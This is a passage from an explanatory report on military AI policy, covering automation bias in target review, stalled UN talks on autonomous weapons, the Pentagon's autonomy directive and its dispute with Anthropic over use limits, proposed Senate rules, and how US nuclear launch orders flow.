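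That crew needed independent evidence, such as the wider air picture or the missing identification codes. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs for reducing automation bias get people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the machine can backfire if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially with people who know little about AI. So a reviewer assessing a supposed weapons store should see the original footage and reports, including any that count against the nomination, not just the software's summary of why it chose the building.

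Such access has to be part of the design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, and therefore proposes certification before the government awards a contract. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) shows what can go wrong when designers know too little about users. In 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot system had run for so long that its tracking became inaccurate, which the crew could not have made up for by taking more care. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

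A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the example, a second person who spent ten minutes on each approved target and caught 60% of the remaining errors would reduce the wrong approvals from eight to about three, which would take 31 more hours. If that person trusted the first reviewer's signature, all eight would still pass. Hospitals commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, as BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes. The Vincennes had something like a second reviewer, but that officer repeated what he heard. It would be safer for the second person to decide before seeing the first one's decision, ideally from different evidence.

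Training should include cases in which the system is wrong. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on. Ordinary experience is not a reliable substitute. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which inexperienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than novices. Completing a course is not enough either. Before a later test of upgraded Patriot software, Hawley's team saw soldiers finish the scheduled training without reaching the required performance. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

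Commanders could also log how often reviewers reject nominations. In the example, where 10% of nominations are wrong, the quick reviewers reject 1.5% and the slow ones 6%. But a low rejection rate might also mean that the software is accurate, and a high one might mean that reviewers distrust it too much. If reviewers know that someone is watching the rate, they may reject a few targets to look careful. The log becomes more useful if it records the reason and the time spent, and if supervisors add some nominations they know to be wrong, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from acting on them. If reviewers approve most of these, the commander knows that their review adds little.

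## Why have UN talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

An army that adopts all these safeguards can still face an enemy that uses none, so rules for both sides would need a treaty. Since 2014 governments have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working on an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding.

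### A veto over rules nobody has to join

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework, with detailed rules in five protocols that each cover one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026, in the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty). The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Its newest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

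The protocols are optional, so Russia could let other states adopt one on autonomous weapons and never join it. But a treaty that most states accept can stigmatise a weapon and, over time, shape customary international law, which binds states regardless of what they have signed. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, raised this concern before accepting an expert report in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that Turkey did not acknowledge the agreed wording as settled customary law, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

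### The rolling text

The talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all CCW members. In 2023 they gave it a mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus and without prejudging the instrument's nature. Governments could therefore draft treaty-like provisions without saying they wanted a treaty.

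The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 that delegates called the rolling text because he kept revising it. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with international humanitarian law. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires.

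Under the draft, all other autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep their use and effects lawful. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. They should also try to reduce automation bias. The draft sets no numerical limits, so a government could argue that limits of six hours and 100 square kilometres comply.

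The ICRC proposed stricter rules in 2021. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand and predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, away from civilians and with a person able to step in. These rules would allow a Phalanx gun to fire at missiles but ban a drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own. The rolling text has no outright ban on targeting people, only a recommendation that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects".

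The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after making large cuts to reach consensus. Delegates described the cuts the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil's delegate said the report had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, as well as the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews of modified weapons, and Norway regretted the loss of the requirement for a person to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

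Delegates also changed their main phrase to "control and human judgment", which, read literally, requires only the judgment to be human. France still took the report to mean that humans control the weapons. Turkey said the phrase did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of use.

### The November conference

A review conference, which the CCW holds about every five years, was due to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a longer schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The ICRC's representative had already told the preparatory meeting that the experts' mandate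 was over and the only sensible next step was to create the instrument.

A dispute over whether observers could speak disrupted the conference's first day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting organisations such as the European Union speak. Once the debate began, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

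Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed in closed meetings.

| When | Proposed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" | Reopens both the task and its legal form |
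| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Around midnight | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Drops the protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Leaves legal force open |
| About 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate" | Drops "prohibitions and restrictions" |

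According to Jurist, the experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the text is drafted whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Løvold's employer wants a treaty, but other reports support the main points of his account. On the Friday, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also described Russia as dragging its feet while negotiators considered a non-binding deal. The evidence about the United States is thinner, because Løvold blames both countries but the specific objections he reports from the last hours are Russian. According to a rumour among delegates, the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

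Dropping the word "negotiate" from the mandate may matter less than campaigners fear. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding convention five years later. Unlike that committee's mandate, the CCW experts' mandate doesn't specify a convention or a protocol. Still, the experts have moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

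### What the governments want

At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law applied fully to weapons that use AI and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions. He said such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form.

The United States praised the September report and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they implement that law. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), the United States largely favours leaving controls to individual states. Before the conference, it joined Russia and Israel in opposing a timetable for a binding instrument. Israel had stressed in September that the experts' elements did not settle what form the outcome would take.

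China supports developing new rules by consensus within the CCW. In 2022 it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described them as lethal weapons that act without any human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. India wanted the experts to continue deliberating. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states "inhabit different security realities".

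Ukraine has reasons to want both more autonomy and tighter rules. It depends on software to get drones past Russian jamming, and its forces have tested systems that choose their own targets. But its civilians live within range of Russian drones that nobody can call back.

States that want a treaty argue that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches" that would weaken international law. In September, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African members, which by Ireland's count meant that a majority of CCW members favoured negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025) wants a broad definition of autonomous weapons, so that prohibitions and duties cover any system that might automate killing. In a statement carried in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, it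 accuses a small group of states of "abusing" the consensus rule to weaken proposals. Those states would reply that they stay in the talks because decisions require consensus.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia is right that no legal vacuum exists. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to drones as they do to rifles. Several prohibitions in the rolling text only repeat those rules, and a treaty limited to such prohibitions would add little.

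But existing law does not specify how long a weapon may search for a target, or whether it may search for people. Lawyers who accept all the existing rules can still disagree about whether a six-hour flight is one attack. The American request for more work on how the law applies is evidence that the law is unclear. That is a reason to write some kind of guidance, though not necessarily new prohibitions.

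States are also not all bound by the same law. The fullest statement of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that the United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not joined. They accept some of its rules as customary law, but not necessarily in the same words. Turkey insisted in September that the report's "must" clauses apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. A new protocol would give its members a common text. The CCW set a precedent in 1995, when it banned blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

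### Definitions and inspection

The September report contains an agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us". This makes much weaker an argument that opponents of a treaty once made, that states could not regulate what they could not define. Before the group adopted the report by consensus, the chair explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class and the weapon picks objects within it, the weapon falls under the description.

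This description closely resembles the Pentagon's distinction and, like it, does not settle what happens when a chosen formation scatters. It is also provisional. But treaties often leave hard cases unresolved, and a two-tier treaty can use a broad definition because most weapons it covers would remain legal.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than one on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but no inspection before a war could rule out a later software change that lets a drone choose its own targets.

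Some violations would leave physical evidence, though, like the missing antennas and the unencrypted module in the Zaporizhzhia drones. But an army could encrypt its modules, and wreckage reaches investigators only after a strike. Records of who set a weapon's targets, area and time limit would help more, if states agreed to keep and share them. In September, delegates cut traceability, which would have been a basis for such records.

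Weak verification is not a reason to reject all rules. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and neither do most of the rules on whom soldiers may attack. The objection is stronger for autonomous weapons because secretly breaking the rules might bring a large military advantage.

### The cost of complying

The size of that advantage depends on what a treaty prohibits. The guidance software that has sharply raised Ukrainian hit rates flies a drone into a target its pilot has chosen. Neither the rolling text nor the ICRC's proposal would ban it. Interceptors that shoot down other drones could also stay in use under both.

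The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would put states that accept it at a greater military disadvantage. A defender short of soldiers might want drones that can find and attack infantry even when jamming cuts the radio link to their operators, and an enemy outside the treaty could use such drones. Governments near Russia take this kind of disadvantage seriously. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the Russian threat.

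Russia claims that autonomous weapons reduce harm. If that is true, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths as well as the loss of a military advantage. Arkin makes the same argument. Supporting it requires test results under battlefield conditions, which Russia has not published.

### Votes, summits and pledges

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single country can block its resolutions, but those resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold presents as evidence of broad support for controls on such weapons.

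Other resolutions concern military AI in general. An Assembly committee approved one by 166 votes to 5 in November 2025, along with another on AI in nuclear command (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against the 2025 one, objecting to a "global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution asked mainly for discussion, so the United States was objecting to what it might lead to.

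UN members discussed military AI in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered decision-support systems such as Maven, and even a ban on using AI in targeting, but reached no consensus. The CCW experts' draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, so even a strong protocol based on it would leave out software like Lavender.

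Governments have made voluntary pledges too. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed the summit's document, and the United States and China did not sign.

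The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise legal reviews, rigorous testing, trained operators and the ability to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. These measures are useful and governments can adopt them quickly, but neither Russia nor China has endorsed the declaration, and nobody can enforce it.

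### A treaty without the main producers

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now seek them outside the CCW, as governments have done twice before. In 1996, CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in 1997. After a CCW conference in 2006 failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, Norway started a similar process that led to a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

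States could also negotiate through the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Russia stayed out, but China joined in 2020, so a major power that is absent at the start may join later.

Either route would allow willing states to adopt the ICRC's ban on targeting people without weakening it to satisfy Russia or the United States. The main objection, which Singapore's delegate raised in September, is that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons did not join. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, because rival forums could deepen divisions. This helps explain why the majority stayed in a forum where one state could block a decision. It wanted Russia and the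 United States to be bound, and their acceptance would be worth more than stronger terms.

The landmine ban affected even countries that never signed it, because trade in mines shrank and using them became embarrassing. The same might happen with autonomous weapons, and India's concern about stigma suggests that governments expect it. But a mine is a recognisable object with few civilian uses, whereas a drone's autonomy may come from a camera, software and a small commercial computer. Members of an outside treaty could stop their own firms from making such weapons, but they could not easily stop the sale of every component. The modules in the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia came from an American company and reached Russia despite US restrictions on such exports.

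## Who sets the limits in the United States?

No treaty is in force, so the main limits on American autonomous weapons come from a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to stricter limits by contract, and a Senate committee drafted its own.

### Two reviews before a weapon is fielded

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines autonomous weapons and requires many of them to pass a review by senior officials. Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The directive sets different criteria for each approval.

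| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Training and demonstrations have shown that it works |
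| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Errors | The design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Suppose a company offers the Army the munition that searches 100 square kilometres for armoured vehicles for six hours. The munition needs both reviews because no operator selects the individual vehicles. It might need both again if the Army later wanted it to target artillery too, or if the company substantially changed its algorithms. Adding a setting in which an operator picks each target would not exempt the munition, because the rule also covers weapons with both modes.

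Formal development starts fairly late, usually after a preliminary design review. Laboratory work and field experiments come earlier, so engineers can build and fly an autonomous prototype before any senior official approves it.

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised defences such as Phalanx, or systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. In 2023 the Pentagon also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they fire at equipment, not people.

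Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told the defence news site Breaking Defense that in this last exemption "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". His example is a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, it could fight them. The directive partly guards against this by barring commanders from using an exempt weapon outside its exemption without the senior approvals. But a robot that enters enemy territory and then defends itself may still fall within the exemption.

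The 2023 text also allows a supervised defensive weapon to be placed away from the base it protects and connected by a network. Breaking Defense interprets this to mean that the weapon may still fire when the network fails and its supervisor can no longer see what it is doing. That interpretation is debatable, because a supervised weapon by definition lets its operator step in. The directive does not specify what such a weapon should do when the link fails, which is when an enemy is most likely to attack.

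The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four officials who take part in it requests a waiver. The directive's general requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply. The paragraph that creates the waiver sets no time limit.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the process. In 2019 a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", which means that the main American safeguard on autonomous weapons had not approved or stopped any in its first seven years. This might be because no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or because the deputy secretary had waived the requirement. The department later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

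Some observers thought the revision would make approvals easier. It added a flowchart and a working group to help programme managers through approval, and Paul Scharre, who has long studied the directive, said the old version had never explained whom to ask. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text an "inadequate response" to the risks. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, described it as "not a policy of self-restraint". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the revision and had earlier written with Scharre on human control, made a similar point, saying the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

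### The missing person in the loop

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says the directive does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people, including American officers, believe it does. It says Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, was "simply wrong" when he said in February 2021 that Pentagon policy did not allow an engagement unless a person somewhere in the process had authorised it.

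Confusion about the directive continued after the revision. In 2026 a Pentagon official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text does not require this. A weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody watching can meet its standard of appropriate human judgment if the senior officials approve it.

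The official may still have been right about what the United States does in practice. Just Security found no reports that the country has fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. The department is also developing systems that could eventually qualify, such as armed autonomous jet skis under a programme called Project Whiplash. If American forces keep a person in the loop today, they do so by choice, and the senior officials could approve something else without changing the directive.

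### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to adopt a new policy on buying AI. Vendors would have to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits, and the company refused.

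In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products the government considers a danger to its systems, and turned to other vendors.

Anthropic's limits still allowed much military work. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that American forces used Claude in January in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and again on the first day of the war with Iran. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war. As long as people approved and launched those attacks, Claude was a decision-support system, which the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover.

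The other vendors face the terms that Anthropic rejected. A company that accepts "any lawful use" cannot object under its contract if the Pentagon builds its model into a lawful autonomous weapon. The directive adds few limits beyond lawfulness, since it bans no type of weapon and its reviews can be waived. A new version of the directive could also change what a company has agreed to without any change to the contract.

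### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security that ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden. Much of NSPM-11 concerns speed. The White House wants national security staff to have access to the most advanced models "without delay", and it wants those models to come from several vendors so that agencies do not depend on one.

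It also addresses the dispute with Anthropic without naming the company. Agencies must ensure that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. An agency head may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The directive's text sets neither this time limit nor this reporting requirement for waivers of the weapons review.

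The memorandum clearly forbids a company to hold a remote off switch, but whether it also forbids a contract term like Anthropic's is less clear. Such a term doesn't physically prevent use, but a company that can end its service when a customer breaks the terms has some power to prevent it. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* takes the broad view that agencies must drop companies that repeatedly limit government use.

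Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests, because the memorandum keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI, but he doubts that people will trust this administration to apply it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what was going into the new directive. He told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war".

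The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 version is the latest one known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new directive without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so some of the current rules could be secret. The 2012 version lasted ten years, but the Pentagon must review any new version every year.

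### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's action in court, with split results so far. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had made two parallel designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

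The two rulings are compatible because a government can have a real security concern about a supplier and also punish the supplier for what it says. Neither ruling decides whether a language model belongs in an autonomous weapon. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since every company that updates its models can influence them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling against the company still stood in mid-November.

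### A command for autonomous warfare

Five days after that ruling, Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), putting it at the same level as the commands that run American operations around the world. Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

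For now the command is mostly a plan. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to the president and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

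Despite its name, the command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities", many of which could be drones steered by a pilot. The directive binds combatant commanders, so the new command's leader would need the same senior approvals as anyone else before fielding a weapon that selects its own targets. The command could still change how the process works in practice. The officials who run the reviews have had few or no cases, and would soon face a four-star officer whose job is to get such systems into service quickly and who can argue that the need is urgent.

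### What Congress may write into law

A directive is an internal order, but a statute would bind the Pentagon until Congress changed it. Congress usually passes such statutes as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, its annual defence policy bill. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a 2027 version, by 18 votes to 9, that includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit these rules to Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, but he voted against the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. Liang traces most of the rules' text to two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to a separate bill from Kelly. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules.

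The text would put the existing review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It then adds requirements that give the phrase more content. As Liang summarises them, systems must:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

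The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Read literally, the requirement for supervision is stricter than the directive. A drone with no antenna for contact with an operator, like those that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, could not meet the requirement. A munition that loses its link to jamming is a harder case, because an operator can supervise it until the enemy jams the link. The records would help investigators establish whether a person or the software chose a target. Delegates in Geneva cut this kind of traceability from their report in September. Patriot crews in 2003 could have learned from a repository of near misses about the false classifications that earlier tests had revealed.

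NOTUS reports that the bill would also reach beyond weapons by forbidding the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. This could cover targeting software that the directive leaves out. The bill does not specify what that judgment would look like, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name on a target list might comply.

Testing could be the weak point. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

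The committee still supports autonomous weapons. In its draft, it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it made its own proposal for a robotics command more than three months before Hegseth's speech. A separate clause would keep AI out of any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That bill mainly directed the Pentagon to update its policy and left it more discretion, though the House Armed Services Committee's text included a programme for reporting AI incidents. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) described the differences between them as unresolved, so the Senate committee's rules were still a proposal.

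### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful use?

The Pentagon has good reason not to want suppliers to control how it uses their products. A commander in the middle of an operation cannot depend on software that a company might switch off because it disapproves. Voters also cannot remove a chief executive, as they can a president. If each vendor forbade different missions, officers would have to know which model they were using to know what they could do with it. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, points out in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz that the government cannot replicate the leading models and cannot easily do without them.

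But a limit on use is different from an off switch, because a company could promise never to interfere with a system in the field and still decline to sell its model for a particular purpose, much as a manufacturer may refuse to certify a part for use in aircraft. The Pentagon can reject those terms and buy from someone else, and it did. It also declared the company a risk, and Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

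The word "lawful" also provides less of a limit than the Pentagon's position suggests. The law of war applies regardless of a contract's terms, but the most specific American rules on how much autonomy a weapon may have are in the directive. The Pentagon writes those rules, can waive the review, and has been rewriting them. A supplier therefore can't secure a fixed limit on autonomy by agreeing to obey current law.

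Suppliers have a different argument based on reliability, which does not depend on anyone's view of war. The maker of a language model has built and tested it mainly for text and code, and knows more than the customer about how it fails. To be 95 percent confident that an autonomous weapon attacks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, under realistic battlefield conditions. AI companies replace their models every few months, and under the directive a substantially different algorithm needs fresh tests and a new review. The Pentagon could freeze and test one version, but it would then be using an old model, and the June memorandum calls for the newest ones without delay.

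The Pentagon can reply that this is a reason to test, and that testing weapons is its job. Horowitz, who is not an ally of this administration, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. Soldiers have an interest in reliability because a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may attack theirs. The proposed cut to the test office makes his confidence harder to share. Even so, an argument from reliability supports a limit only until a model passes the tests. It does not support Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance, because better software does not make mass surveillance less objectionable.

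A ban on fully autonomous use would also not prevent the errors that have drawn the most attention. Early in the war with Iran, an American missile hit a girls' school and killed 175 people. The building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, and the targeting data was reportedly out of date, which a contract keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons would not have fixed. People speculated about Claude's part in the strike, but the technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, put far more of the blame on the Maven targeting system and the officials behind it. "People failed to update a database," he wrote, and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

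A supplier's limit is therefore defensible as a statement of what its product is fit for, but much less so as a substitute for public rules, because it binds only one company and the Pentagon can switch vendors. Nguyen thinks the authority belongs with Congress. If the Senate committee's text became law, "any lawful use" would exclude a weapon that no operator can supervise or stop, so a company could accept that phrase and still get much of what Anthropic wanted on weapons. It would get less on surveillance, where Liang finds the committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

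## How is a nuclear launch ordered, and where could AI enter?

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and might do so within ten minutes of a warning. By contrast, the US directive on autonomous weapons does not name the person who must decide on a strike. A system called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) brings the warning to the president and carries the order to the crews. It consists of sensors, people, procedures and communication links. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components, which the armed forces added piecemeal over decades.

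Nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) must meet an "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a president's order, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and must never be able to launch a weapon without one. These aims conflict because a change that speeds up a launch can also leave less time to discover that a warning of attack was false.

### From warning to launch

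Suppose Russia fires long-range missiles at the United States. Satellites detect the heat of the engines within minutes of liftoff. Radars in places like Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles later, once they rise above the horizon. Because satellites and radars measure different things, a single fault is unlikely to fool both.

Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, assess whether the signals are real. If they seem to be, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) describes the next steps. A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president chooses a plan or, if there is time, asks Strategic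 Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another. He proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit", and the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.

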